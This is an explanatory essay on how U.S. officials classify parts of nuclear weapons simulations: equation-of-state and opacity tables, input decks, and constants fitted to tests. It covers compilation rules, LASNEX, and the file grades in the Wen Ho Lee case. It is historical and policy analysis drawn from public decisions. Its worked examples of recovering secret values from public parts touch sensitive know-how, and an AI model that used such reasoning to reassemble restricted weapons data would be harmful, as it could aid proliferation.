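For materials under pressure, officials have drawn the line through the data themselves. A fluid solver needs an equation of state because the laws of motion leave it one equation short. In one dimension, conservation of mass, momentum and energy gives three equations, but there are four unknowns: density, velocity, energy and pressure. For a simple gas the missing equation is

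p = (γ − 1)ρe

where p is pressure, ρ is density, e is the energy per unit of mass and γ is a constant of about 1.4 for air. Metals under extreme pressure do not obey anything so simple, so scientists build tables from experiments and theory.

In 1946 officials released the theoretical methods for determining equations of state and opacities, as long as the examples were unclassified. Decisions on equations of state themselves came more slowly. (The atomic number in the table is the number of protons in an atom's nucleus. A megabar is about a million times atmospheric pressure, and a kilobar about a thousand times.)

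| Year | Equations of state released | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Experimental studies of elements below atomic number 90 | The methods must not reveal anything critical to building weapons |
| 1967 | Studies of all elements | Only under conditions that reveal nothing classified |
| 1972 | Certain materials | Only those without significance for weapon design |
| 1983 | Data calculated from theoretical models | No limit below atomic number 72; from 72 up, only pressures where the data are not useful for weapon design |
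| 1989 | Static data for elements 93 and above | Up to 20 kilobars for neptunium and plutonium, and up to 1 megabar for heavier elements |
| 2006 | Compounds of one actinide atom with one bismuth atom | None |
| 2018 | Static and dynamic data for elements 72 to 89 | Only above 10 megabars |

Static data come from a press that holds a sample under steady pressure, while dynamic data come from shock waves that compress the sample for a tiny fraction of a second.

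The earlier limits depend on purpose or significance, and an outsider cannot apply them without knowing what weapon designers find useful. Later limits are numerical, and the one for plutonium rose slowly. In 1958 officials released plutonium's density, sound speed and several other properties at pressures up to 10,000 atmospheres, except for information of special interest to the weapons program. The 1989 limit of 20 kilobars is about twice as high.

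The U.S. Department of Energy's *Classification Guidance for Equation of State* contains the decision to declassify data on actinide monobismuthides, compounds of bismuth with heavy elements such as uranium and plutonium, "at any static or dynamic pressure". The only reason it gives is the Atomic Energy Act's formula that publication would pose no undue risk. The Federation of American Scientists' index of released memos, *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, dates the decision to March 8, 2005, but the department's own bulletin gives March 8, 2006. The bulletin is the better authority because the department issued it to put the decision into effect, and the matching day and month suggest that the index has the wrong year.

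The decision of April 4, 2018 applies to atomic numbers above 71 and below 90 and to pressures above 10 megabars, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Issues More Declassification Decisions*. The higher pressures may have been released first because powerful lasers had brought them within reach of unclassified experiments.

On the same day, the department declassified some output from LASNEX, a simulation code for laser fusion, and another item whose subject it deleted from the released memo. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the department apparently treats that subject as "unclassified controlled nuclear information", which is exempt from disclosure even though it is not classified.

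Classification limits on opacities are similar, but they also depend on how detailed the data are. In 1993 the Department of Energy released most information on hohlraums for laboratory fusion with peak temperatures up to 350 electronvolts, or about 4 million °C. A hohlraum is a small hollow chamber that fills with X-rays when lasers or particle beams heat it. The department kept experimental opacities at each wavelength classified for elements above atomic number 71 if the material was hotter than 50 electronvolts, but it allowed the release of averages over all wavelengths for every element up to 350 electronvolts.

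A related 1993 decision on the fuel capsules for such experiments excluded any calculation or measurement that would reveal a classified equation of state or opacity. As with the steel ball's cooling curve, people can work out the underlying numbers from the results even if nobody releases the table.

### Tungsten, gold and uranium against the 2018 line

Whether the 2018 decision covers an entry in an equation-of-state table depends only on the element and the pressure. For example, a physicist with tables for tungsten, gold and uranium, each with one entry at 5 megabars and one at 20, can tell which of the six entries the decision covers without looking at the entries themselves.

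| Element | Atomic number | Entry at 5 megabars | Entry at 20 megabars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 74 | Not covered: pressure too low | Declassified |
| Gold | 79 | Not covered: pressure too low | Declassified |
| Uranium | 92 | Not covered: pressure too low, element too heavy | Not covered: element too heavy |

An entry that the 2018 decision does not cover keeps its earlier status, so it is not necessarily classified. If a theoretical model produced the gold entry at 5 megabars, the 1983 decision applies, and the entry is unclassified unless it is useful for designing weapons. The published decision does not list the pressures at which data are useful for that purpose, so the physicist would need a reviewer with access to the guides.

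Elements just outside the range differ in status. Lutetium (atomic number 71) is one below the range in the 2018 decision, but calculated data for it had been unclassified since 1983. Thorium (atomic number 90) is one above the range and had no such general release. If the physicist replaced pure uranium with a one-to-one compound of uranium and bismuth, both entries would be unclassified under the 2006 decision.

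The tables also have to be distributed as files. If she saved all six entries in one file, the file would take the classification of its most sensitive entry. Splitting it by element and pressure might allow her to publish part of it, although the dividing line for gold, 10 megabars, doesn't mark any physical change in the metal.

### Open software for tables that may be closed

Los Alamos has maintained a library of material tables called SESAME since the 1970s. The library identifies each material by a number and stores its pressure and energy on a grid of densities and temperatures. Some materials also have tables of opacity or electrical conductivity. Because many simulation codes can read the format, a user can change the material in a calculation without rewriting the solver.

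The laboratory also develops singularity-eos, an open-source software library that supplies equations of state to simulation codes. The library includes formulas for simple cases such as the ideal gas above. It can also read SESAME tables, but users have to obtain those separately.

What the software does with a table is mostly interpolation. Say that an invented material has a pressure of 10 units at density 1 and 30 units at density 2, with the temperature fixed. A solver asks for the pressure at density 1.25. That density lies a quarter of the way between the two entries, so the simplest method returns

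10 + 0.25 × (30 − 10) = 15

Given a table for another material, the same line of code returns a different answer. Real interpolation routines are more elaborate than this, and the software has to keep pressure and energy consistent with each other, but none of that code needs to contain facts about a particular metal. A laboratory could save a classified table in the same format, and the published software would read it just as it reads an open one.

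The separation of software from data depends on the programmers. If a developer copied a few values from a restricted table into a test that checks the interpolation, the software would contain restricted data. The transport programs with built-in cross sections would have had this problem throughout. While their data were secret, nobody could have released one without first removing the numbers.

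### Why nuclear data became more open

Other countries measure cross sections themselves. *Tables of Neutron Thermal Cross Sections, Westcott Factors, Resonance Integrals* (2025) notes that Europe, Japan, China and Russia all maintain their own libraries. An American ban on publishing cross sections would now deny an adversary very little. The cross section of uranium-235 was just as discoverable in 1946, when officials kept it secret, but fewer countries had reactors and accelerators then, so secrecy could cause a longer delay.

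Equations of state are discoverable too, but with more difficulty. *A Review of Equation-of-State Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Materials*, which grew out of a 2017 workshop, openly compares models of hydrogen, plastics, beryllium and other light materials. Its contributors came from American, French, British and Chinese institutions, several of them weapons laboratories. Their models typically differed by 5 to 10%, and by much more in some conditions. No single model matched all the measurements on deuterium, a form of hydrogen and one of the simplest materials. If experts who share their results still disagree about deuterium, a country working alone on heavy metals may need a long time to get reliable tables, so secrecy can still cause a significant delay.

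A second possible reason for the difference is that equations of state depend more heavily on nuclear tests. There is some support for this in the Department of Energy's list, which discloses that Livermore's "hydronuclear" experiments at the Nevada Test Site, between 1954 and 1966, included work on equations of state. But the published rules do not closely follow the origin of the data. The 1959 exception covered nuclear data from weapon tests only if the data would reveal something significant about the detonations. The 1983 decision left some data classified that came from theoretical models alone, so a table for uranium could be classified even if it was calculated without any test results.

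Civilian demand fits the history of cross sections better. The 1950 appendix served research reactors, the releases of the mid-1950s served nuclear power, and the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor development division sponsored CSEWG in 1966. Demand from fusion researchers may also explain the 1993 decisions, one of which concerned the use of laser fusion for energy. But civilian demand does not explain everything, since the restrictions on ENDF/B-V came when the nuclear power industry was already large, and no industry wanted data on bismuth compounds of plutonium.

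Demand doesn't explain what officials chose to keep secret either. In 1972 and again in 1983, they said they were withholding equations of state because of their usefulness or significance for weapon design. Uranium cross sections are also useful for weapon design, but the nuclear power industry cannot operate without them, and several countries publish their own. Few people outside weapons work need to know how uranium behaves at millions of atmospheres.

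## Input decks and constants fitted to nuclear tests

A foreign laboratory can measure a cross section, but not the dimensions that American designers chose for a particular warhead. It generally has to get those from a person or a document, and the most compact such document is an input deck.

### What a weapon deck contains

The steel ball's deck gave a shape, a radius, a material and two temperatures. A weapon deck has the same kinds of entry. According to the glossary in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Indictment* of Wen Ho Lee, it typically contains "exact dimensions and other geometrical information" about a particular weapon before detonation, as well as its materials and their initial conditions. One archive in the case consisted of eight decks, with no solver or data library, and the indictment still describes it as Secret Restricted Data.

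Unlike a written report, a deck can't leave out a dimension the calculation needs, because the program won't run properly without it. But it does leave out whatever the calculation doesn't need, such as instructions for machining the parts, and people disputed during the Lee case whether a deck amounted to an "electronic blueprint".

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint DOE/DoD Topical Classification Guide for Nuclear Assembly Systems* (1997), or TCG-NAS-2, is one of the guides that reviewers use, and the department has released a heavily redacted copy. The guide's introduction applies the same classifications to nuclear weapons, test devices, training configurations, and "models and replicas", so a wooden mock-up with the right dimensions could be as secret as the original. The introduction doesn't mention input decks, but a deck is in effect a numerical replica. One of the few notes left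 in the later chapters reads "Classify the same as the information revealed", but the censors deleted the topic it belongs to.

According to the guide, information about a specified weapon, such as one with a warhead number, often has a different classification level from information about weapons in general. A comment line that names the warhead could therefore change a deck's classification, even though comments don't affect the solver.

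### Public decks and harmless objects

The format of a deck is often public. MCNP, a Los Alamos program that simulates the random paths of neutrons and other particles, had more than 10,000 users worldwide by 2013, according to the US National Academies. Reactor designers, medical physicists and astrophysicists all need calculations of this kind. Every MCNP user has to know the format to write a deck.

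Many finished decks are public too. Nuclear engineers publish them for critical assemblies such as the plutonium assembly Jezebel. An international handbook describes these experiments in enough detail for readers to write their own decks. A deck can give the exact size of a piece of plutonium and still be unclassified, because the experiment it describes is published.

One archive in the Lee case held 55 files, of which 42 were unclassified and 13 were Confidential Restricted Data. Both groups included contours, which describe the size and shape of components. The unclassified files concerned explosively formed penetrators, conventional munitions in which an explosive shapes a piece of metal into a projectile. The contours in the classified files were for a class of primaries (a primary is the first stage of a nuclear weapon).

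If someone replaced every material in a weapon deck with water, the calculation would become meaningless, but the deck would still contain the weapon's dimensions and would presumably stay classified. If they instead kept only the file layout and replaced all the contents with those of the steel ball's deck, nothing secret would remain.

TCG-NAS-2 contains something close to a public input deck. A table headed "Multipurpose Test Object" lists the material, density, and inner and outer radius of each layer in an object made of plastic and metal. A solver needs little else to set up the geometry. The guide marks the table unclassified, and the censors left it in a copy from which they deleted even the titles of all nine chapters.

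The historian Alex Wellerstein obtained that copy through a freedom of information request. Wellerstein (2024) writes in *Did Sandia use a thermonuclear secondary in a product logo?* that the censors also removed general terms such as "gun-type" and "implosion". He thinks the test object is a deliberately "unclassified shape", similar enough to a weapon in form and materials to show whether a code could handle a real one, but with no relevance to actual designs. The surrounding text is missing from the released copy, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one.

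Britain's weapons laboratory at Aldermaston used a similar object in the 1990s, a dummy called the MACE assembly, to check calculations of how structures vibrate. Wellerstein compares it to the Utah teapot, the shape computer graphics programmers traditionally use to test their software. Laboratories can use such an object to publish a calculation and discuss its errors with outsiders without using a weapon deck.

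### Fitting a code to nuclear tests

A dummy can show whether a program handles layers and curved surfaces correctly, but not whether it accurately predicts a nuclear explosion. Designers relied on nuclear tests for that. The United States carried out 1,030 tests, plus 24 jointly with Britain, according to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012).

Developers used the tests to adjust the codes as well as to check them. Some of the physics was poorly understood or would have taken too much computing time, so they used approximate models with adjustable numbers, often called knobs. They simulated a device that had already been tested, compared the result with the measurements and changed the numbers until the two agreed. This is called calibration, or tuning. The engineer did something similar with her heat transfer coefficient.

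The National Academies' *Glossary*, part of a 2009 review of how the laboratories assess weapons, distinguishes three kinds of number in a simulation:

- Physical inputs define the object, for example its size, shape and material. They belong in the input deck.
- Input parameters describe how materials behave. They normally come from the data library.
- Knobs force the calculation to agree with measurements of the whole event. "There is no firm physics in a knob."

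If the engineer's program always gave answers that were 5% too low and she multiplied them by a factor to correct them, that factor would be a knob.

Test results can also affect the data library, because developers may select input parameters that best fit underground nuclear tests. ENDF/B evaluators made the same kind of adjustment publicly when they fitted plutonium data to the Jezebel critical experiment. If the experiment is a weapon test, the resulting table could contain information from a secret measurement even though its entries look like ordinary material properties.

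The clearest public example of test information inside a solver is a program the indictment calls Code K. It calculates the nuclear yield of a primary and contains "normalization factors to actual experimentally tested weapons systems", which scale calculated results to match measured ones. The archive held its entire source code, which the indictment describes as Secret Restricted Data. The indictment doesn't specify how many factors there were, how many weapons they came from, or whether they were the reason for the classification.

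Test yields can themselves be sensitive. The U.S. Department of Energy's 1997 guide lists weapon yields as an example of "design-related" Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Officials have published the yields of some tests and only a range for others.

### What a fitted constant gives away

How much a constant like those in Code K reveals is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose a program calculates some output Y of a device as

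Y = c · f

where f is the solver's uncorrected answer and c is a constant fitted to tests. All the numbers here are invented and have no particular units.

If the constant c is fitted to a single test, and the solver's uncorrected answer was 2 and the measurement was 3, the developer sets c to 1.5. Anyone with the program and the deck for that test can run the solver, get 2, multiply it by 1.5 and recover the measurement exactly. Someone who has the program without the deck doesn't know the uncorrected answer and learns only that it was a third too low.

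In the Lee case, a different archive contained an input deck for Code K. The indictment doesn't say whether that deck described a device used to set one of the factors.

Now suppose the developer wants one constant to serve two tests. The uncorrected answers are 2 and 4, and the measurements are 3 and 5. The first test would need a constant of 1.5 and the second 1.25, so no value fits both. A common compromise is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors:

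(3 − 2c)² + (5 − 4c)²

The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to c is zero. For any number of tests, this gives

c = Σfᵢyᵢ / Σfᵢ²

where fᵢ is the uncorrected answer for test i and yᵢ is the measurement. In this case

c = (2 × 3 + 4 × 5) / (2² + 4²) = 26/20 = 1.3

The calibrated program now returns 2.6 and 5.2, so it gets both tests slightly wrong. A reader who knows the constant and both uncorrected answers can work out that

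2y₁ + 4y₂ = 26

The true measurements, 3 and 5, satisfy this equation, but so do 1 and 6, or 5 and 4. The constant therefore determines only a weighted combination of the two results. The test with the larger uncorrected answer has more effect on c, since changing y₂ by one unit changes c by 0.2, while the same change in y₁ changes it by 0.1.

That protection is weaker than it looks. A reader who learns from another source that the first measurement was 3 can calculate that the second was 5. Without another source, she can still use the program's answers as estimates. If she trusts them to within 20%, the first measurement lies between 2.08 and 3.12, and by the equation above the second lies between 4.94 and 5.46. A more accurate program would narrow both ranges.

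Extra constants reveal more. If the developer uses two, so that Y = a·f + b, he can match both tests perfectly with a = 1 and b = 1, and a reader with the two decks can recover both measurements. In a simple fit of this kind, each constant supplies at most one equation, and each test adds one unknown. One constant fitted to a thousand tests says very little about any of them, whereas a thousand constants might give away every result. (The weights of a neural network are also numbers fitted to data, and there can be billions of them.)

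Old versions of a program can supply further equations. A developer who had only the first test would have set the constant to 1.5, then changed it to 1.3 after the second test. Someone with both versions and both decks can work out the first measurement from the old constant and then the second from the new one, although neither version alone would be enough to recover both.

In real weapons codes, some parameters are set partly by judgment. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 review, describes people setting adjustable parameters to values that they "believe are reasonable" and that best fit some chosen set of data, then comparing the simulations with test data. (QMU, the quantification of margins and uncertainties, is the laboratories' method of comparing a weapon's margin against failure with the uncertainty in the calculation.) A reader who doesn't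 know which tests were in the set, or how far people departed from the best fit on judgment, cannot write down the equations with any confidence.

A fitted constant also absorbs numerical errors that have nothing to do with the test. With one-second steps, the engineer's program cools the steel ball a little too fast. To get the right temperature after a minute, she would have to lower the cooling constant k from 0.04 to 0.0392 per second. With half-second steps, she would need 0.0396 for the same ball and the same measurement. If she took 0.0392 for the true constant and calculated the ball's radius from it, her answer would be 2% too large. The 2009 review found that the weapons laboratories did not measure such numerical errors separately, so these were mixed with errors in the physics.

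The number of tests behind a constant also depends on how a laboratory works. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* reports that, around 2007, Los Alamos concentrated on how the calculated yield of a given weapon changed when its inputs varied, while Livermore tried to build one model that explained tests of many different primaries. These were approaches to estimating uncertainty, and they don't show how either laboratory had set the constants in its codes. But a constant that has to serve many primaries should be harder to trace to any one of them.

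### When a constant is useful but reveals no single result

A constant fitted to a thousand tests would be the safest by this arithmetic, but it might also be the most valuable to a foreign designer, who doesn't need to know what happened in any particular test if the program already gives him the right answer. The department's broad 1990s definition of design information could cover such a constant because it is useful, even if nobody could work out a test's yield from it.

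The Department of Energy used similar reasoning to justify Sigma 18, the access category that included weapon design codes, but it has since abolished that category. Its order of August 5, 2026 leaves only Sigmas 14, 15 and 20 active, although its 2026 booklet for reviewers still lists Sigma 18. Abolishing the category did not declassify the codes, and people still need the right clearance and a need to know. But the extra restrictions on Sigma data, including the ban on sending it over SIPRNET, no longer apply to a code merely because it used to be in Sigma 18.

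A stolen calibration has limited use. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) says that the calibrations in early codes depended on the details of individual weapon designs, and that the codes could not predict what would happen outside the range of the tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory likewise acknowledged that tuning had worked for similar weapons and that different ones had needed new tests. A foreign designer would therefore benefit much more from the constants if he copied an American weapon than if he used the code on a very different design of his own, so the input deck and the calibrated code are more useful together.

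### Calibration after 1992

American designers ran into the same limits after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Weapons aged, and some replacement parts used different materials from the originals. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) warned that the old calibrations might no longer apply. The laboratories set out to replace adjustable models with ones based on a better understanding of the physics, which would need less fitting or ideally none.

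The older programs, or legacy codes, remained valuable in the meantime because they were well calibrated. Designers understood their strengths and weaknesses, and developers could check a new code against their results. In 2009 NNSA nevertheless planned to stop funding their further development. It wanted to reach a "point of sustainability", at which the laboratories could predict a weapon's behaviour more confidently from physics than by extrapolating from old tests. It estimated that eliminating the main knobs would require computers capable of a billion billion operations per second. Livermore's El Capitan passed that speed in 2024.

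By 2012, officials were reporting that modern codes had fewer of the parameters that once required a nuclear test to set. But in 2013, code developers told the National Academies that they still could not reliably predict several key phenomena without "problem-dependent calibration". In 2023, the National Academies wrote that the tools used to design the current stockpile "continue to rely heavily on calibration with underground test data". None of these accounts includes the number of fitted constants that remain.

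Removing an adjustable parameter from a code doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the tests. Suppose a developer tries five physical models without adjusting any of them and keeps the one that best matches the old measurements. No number in the program has been fitted, but the choice of model still carries a little information about the tests. In one analysis that laboratory staff presented for the 2013 review, the choice of model affected a simulated implosion more than varying the parameters within a model did.

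A reviewer who wants to release one solver from a design code therefore has to find out where its constants came from and why the developers chose its models. The National Academies found that this could be difficult. A typical Livermore design code had between 750,000 and a million lines, not counting shared libraries, and neither Livermore nor Los Alamos had systematically documented the physics and algorithms in such codes, relying instead on the developers' memories. If the developer who added a constant has retired, a cautious reviewer may find it easier to keep the solver secret than to establish that the constant came from a textbook.

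## Parts that are unclassified alone and classified together

A reviewer who clears a solver for release has usually looked at it by itself. The person who downloads it may already have a table of material properties and an input deck, and the three together can reveal something that none reveals separately. American rules deal with this through association and compilation, which are easy to confuse because both can turn unclassified facts into a classified document.

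### Association and compilation

Under the eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, a subpart of Part 1045, association applies when combining two or more different unclassified facts in a specific way produces a classified statement. It also applies when a combination that includes classified facts warrants a higher level or a more restrictive category than the facts had separately.

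Suppose a laboratory has publicly announced a project called Heron, and a supplier's website lists the laboratory as a buyer of blue ceramic. The laboratory has forty projects, so these facts don't reveal which one uses the ceramic. If a classification guide protects the connection, a memo stating that Heron uses blue ceramic is classified, even though the project and the purchase are both public. The same kind of rule keeps secret which public codes weapon designers use.

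Compilation applies to a large number of often similar items whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to justify classification, or a higher level of it. Suppose the laboratory's canteen posts the number of lunches it serves each day. A reader learns nothing from a figure of 412 for one Tuesday, and little from any two figures, because the numbers vary so much. A full year of figures, in order, might show that about sixty people arrived in March and left in October, which is when Heron ran its main experiment.

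Reviewers also mark associations and compilations differently. Some agencies label each paragraph with its own classification, a practice called portion marking. In an association, every portion that contains part of the associated information gets the classification level of the whole statement. Reviewers never portion mark a compilation, presumably because no single portion contains the secret. According to Sinkula, a compilation must also carry a warning not to use it as a source for classifying other documents. Without the warning, someone might copy the figure 412 from the classified list and mark it secret.

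Who decides depends on whether a guide already covers the case. The regulation's definition of association doesn't address missing guide topics, so the association entries in the last column come from the regulation's general rule for missing guidance.

| | A guide topic applies | No guide topic applies |
|---|---|---|
| Association, Restricted Data | Derivative classifier | Director of the Office of Classification |
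| Association, Formerly Restricted Data | Derivative classifier | Energy and Defense Departments jointly |
| Compilation, Restricted Data | Derivative classifier | Director of the Office of Classification |
| Compilation, Formerly Restricted Data | Derivative classifier | The director or an authorized Defense Department official |

### The Keystone Principle

The Los Alamos handbook adds a corollary, which it calls the Keystone Principle, that nobody may divide classified information into components that are all unclassified. Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1993) quotes the Department of Energy's guides, which specify that the components include "contextual information". Quist compares the principle to a jigsaw puzzle. If the finished picture is secret, at least one key piece has to be secret too, or anybody could assemble it from public pieces.

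The reference to context makes this consistent with association, even though Heron and the ceramic are both public and the statement about them is not. Besides the project and the material, the statement has a third component, the connection between them, which isn't public. If Heron were the laboratory's only project, anyone could infer the connection from the two public facts, and the laboratory would have broken the Keystone Principle by releasing both.

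The canteen figures are harder to explain this way, because they are all public and a reader can put them in order without any further information.

### Whether collecting public facts can make them secret

The main objection to classifying a compilation of unclassified items is that an adversary who can obtain every item can also compile them. Quist argues that classifying the compilation then costs money, protects nothing and makes the classification system less credible. He proposes leaving a compilation unclassified if all its components are unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance.

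The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, took the same view in a 1958 bulletin: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." Another bulletin a year later dealt with shipping and production records that were harmless individually but revealed an important total. The commission solved this by classifying enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. By that reasoning, the laboratory should stop posting its daily lunch figures, because keeping an annual list secret would achieve nothing while the daily figures were still posted.

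Quist also argues that because releasing one unclassified item causes no damage, releasing any number of them causes none. By the same arithmetic, a hundred Confidential items that each cause one unit of damage could together cause as much as one Secret item that causes a hundred. This assumes that damage adds up item by item, which it often doesn't. For example, all the digits of a safe's combination together will open the safe, though no single digit will. His practical objection still holds, however, because a thief who can read each digit separately doesn't need a list of them.

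Completeness is also hard to define. Quist repeats a hypothetical case from a 1982 article in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say whether 23 locations, or 499, would be classified. A derivative classifier who picked a number would be making an original classification decision, which she has no authority to make.

American courts have been more sympathetic to compilation than Quist is, though the cases he discusses concern military and foreign policy information rather than Restricted Data. In 1976 a judge ordered the Defense Department to release the unclassified titles in an index of research reports, which in practice meant the whole index. But in 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold readiness ratings for its 168 major combat units, even though an Army regulation had described a single unit's ratings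 as unclassified. The trial judge had pointed out that different people could request the ratings one at a time. By then the Army had changed its regulation to make each unit's ratings Confidential, as Quist's rule would have required from the start. In 1987 an appeals court accepted the compilation theory but wanted to know how many of the withheld entries were already in a catalogue available at public libraries.

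The usual reply to the objection is that the person compiling the material can add information. Quist accepts this when that person uses expertise, for example to pick out the reliable measurements from many published ones. If a weapons laboratory chose twelve public data tables out of a thousand and vouched for them, the tables would remain public, but the laboratory's selection would be new information. Arrangement can also add information. In 1978 a court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its study papers, including the unclassified titles, because the dates and order would have shown when particular issues concerned the President. The judge left open the possibility of requesting the same titles in scrambled order.

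The current regulation goes further than Quist would, since it allows completeness alone to justify classification, even if the compiler is not an expert. It limits this power by requiring "sufficient value" and by sending cases without a guide topic to the director. The test in the Code of Federal Regulations of whether information is already widely known presumably applies to compilations too, although this isn't explicit in the regulation.

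This answer works well for selection but less well for completeness, where the compilation mainly saves an adversary labour. Quist considers an exception for compilations that took great effort to produce, and mentions fifteen person-years as a possible threshold. He rejects it because collecting alone takes no scientific skill. That isn't very convincing, because fifteen years of clerical work would delay an adversary as much as fifteen years of laboratory work. But software can now do much of the collecting, so the delay is often short.

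### A simulation in three parts

If a simulation is classified as a whole, the Keystone Principle limits how a laboratory can classify its solver, data library and input deck. The three parts and the information about how they fit together cannot all be unclassified. The principle allows all seven combinations in which at least one part is classified, including a secret deck with an open solver and library, or an open deck with a secret library. To choose among these seven, a reviewer needs guide topics that cover what each part reveals.

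Nor is it enough to classify one part, because the remaining parts may give it away, as the steel ball's cooling curve gave away its radius. Take an invented solver that multiplies a size s from the deck by a material property p from the library to get an output y:

y = s × p

Let the size s be 3 and p be 4, so that the output y is 12. Suppose that only the size is secret. The laboratory classifies the deck and publishes the solver, the library and the output. The simulation as a whole satisfies the Keystone Principle, but anyone can divide 12 by 4 and recover the size. In effect, the laboratory has split the secret size into two unclassified components, p and y. The principle therefore applies again to the size, and the laboratory has to keep either p or y secret as well. If any competent laboratory can measure p, it makes more sense to protect y.

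If the deck is public and the material property is secret, the same arithmetic reveals the property. Real solvers are much harder to reverse because they combine many inputs, and different inputs can produce nearly the same result.

Labels can matter as much as numbers. A deck might refer only to "material 1" and "material 2", with a separate file identifying them as steel and water. If the laboratory wanted to publish everything else, it would have to classify that file. Doing so would protect little, because anyone who knows the density of steel would recognize the material in the data library.

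### LASNEX

LASNEX is a real code with this problem. It simulates targets for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other beams compress and heat a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025) credits the physicist George Zimmerman with creating it. Development began in 1970, when Livermore generalized the laser models of an earlier one-dimensional code. LASNEX was the first two-dimensional code to include all the relevant physics, from the absorption of laser light to fusion burn. Researchers at Los Alamos and Sandia also use it.

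At first, the calculations were secret because of their subject. From 1964, any use of a laser that ignited fusion fuel was Restricted Data. In December 1970, the AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-36* listed theoretical calculations of laser-driven implosions to high compression as Secret Restricted Data. A LASNEX run of that kind would have been secret whether or not the code itself was classified.

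Officials then declassified information about the targets in stages, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's list of declassification decisions. In 1972 they released the idea of imploding a simple uniform pellet with a laser. In 1974 they released the design and performance of layered pellets, along with two- and three-dimensional calculations of them. Targets that the beam heats indirectly, through radiation, remained more sensitive, and in 1979 officials acknowledged only that some targets work this way.

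By 1990 the code's status had become a separate issue, and that year's decisions gave LASNEX as an example of a classified code. Officials released a list of calculated performance values for one class of small, indirectly heated capsules, even if the values were identified as LASNEX results, provided the calculations were one- or two-dimensional. The exception was the fuel's convergence, the ratio of its starting radius to its final radius. Its calculated values remained classified, although measured values were unclassified.

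Under the 1990 rules, calculations for small capsules that the beam strikes directly were generally unclassified if they used unclassified codes. Calculations with classified codes stayed under the older guidance.

The department released much more in December 1993. Researchers abroad were publishing work that often duplicated secret American results, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). But several of the new decisions made an exception for "results from classified codes". For capsules, the department allowed totals and averages from these codes, such as the energy released, but not detailed results. For hohlraums and energy applications, the exception was to last until the Office of Declassification reviewed it.

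So the department's list shows that a code's classification could restrict its output, even for targets that were no longer secret. The list doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that, by the arithmetic above, detailed results for a known target could expose the physics or data inside the code. Another is that a prediction published beside a measurement would show how accurate the code was. The second would better explain the rule on convergence, but both are inferences.

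The restriction on LASNEX probably lasted in some form until April 4, 2018, the Federation of American Scientists' date for *Declassification Determination*. In that decision Moury, an associate under secretary at the Department of Energy, declassified "all output results" from LASNEX for unclassified fusion targets, "other than data classified by other topics". *Declassification Determination* gives no history and no reason beyond the usual legal formula. The survival of the earlier restriction until then is also an inference, though a strong one, because nobody needs to declassify results that are already unclassified.

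Without the exception for other topics, anyone could declassify a table by having LASNEX print it. Suppose a physicist simulates an unclassified plastic capsule inside a metal hohlraum. Her output file contains the fuel temperature at each moment, the total energy released and a copy of the opacity table that the code read for the metal. All three are output, and the temperatures and energy are unclassified unless another topic covers them. The opacities stay classified if another topic classifies them.

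Moury's decision covers the output and does not mention the code. Livermore now describes LASNEX as export-controlled, but that doesn't establish whether any version is still classified. So the deck and most of the output can be public while the solver and some of its tables are not. This is one of the seven combinations that the Keystone Principle permits.

The decision also sets no limit on how many results people may publish. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that its researchers have trained AI models on tens of thousands of simulations from HYDRA, a newer code for the same kind of target, to help predict the outcomes of experiments. Someone with a large enough collection of LASNEX results could presumably train a model to imitate LASNEX for similar targets, without access to its source code. If every result in the collection were unclassified, an official could withhold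 the collection only by classifying it as a compilation.

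## How the files in the Wen Ho Lee case were graded, part by part

A laboratory can classify a code, its tables and its input decks differently, but outsiders almost never learn how officials graded a particular set of files. The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee is an exception because the 1999 indictment, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, lists 19 archives and one extra tape, with the contents and classification level of each.

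### What Lee copied

From 1980 to December 1998, Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons, where he specialized in fluid motion. The laboratory's computers had a secure partition for people with Q clearances and an open partition for unclassified work. Staff were allowed to move unclassified files from the secure side to the open side, but the system relied on them to check the contents and mark the files correctly.

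According to the indictment, Lee gathered classified files into archives in 1993 and 1994, marked them as unclassified, moved them to the open partition and copied them to portable tapes. In 1997 he made another tape, Tape N, from newer files. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh put the total at the equivalent of 400,000 pages and the time he spent at nearly 40 hours over 70 days (*Statement for the Record*, 2000). Seven of his ten tapes were missing when the grand jury indicted him, and he said he had destroyed them.

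### The files and their levels

The indictment refers to codes by letter. A secondary is a thermonuclear weapon's second stage, which the primary sets off. All the levels in the table are for Restricted Data.

| Archive | Contents | Level |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | Source of Code A, which designs secondaries, and its routines for reading opacity tables | Secret |
| File 3 | Eight input decks for Code A, with details of specific weapons | Secret |
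| File 4 | Two complete design codes, 23 input decks, Secret equation-of-state files and an unclassified analysis program, Code C | Secret |
| File 5 | Classified and unclassified tables of equations of state and opacities | Secret |
| Files 8 and 11 | Source of Code H, which can be used to study the implosion of primaries | Confidential |
| File 12 | 22 unclassified files and three Confidential images from simulations of a primary | Confidential |
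| File 13 | Source of Code G, which tests radiation transport, an index of its variables, and unclassified routines for reading material tables | Secret |
| File 17 | Ten unclassified files, a Confidential input deck and a Secret description of a class of primaries | Secret |
| File 19 | 14 files, including a Secret equation of state and a Secret opacity table | Secret |
| Tape N | Source of Code B, the newest code for primaries, with input decks, an equation of state and experimental data | Secret |

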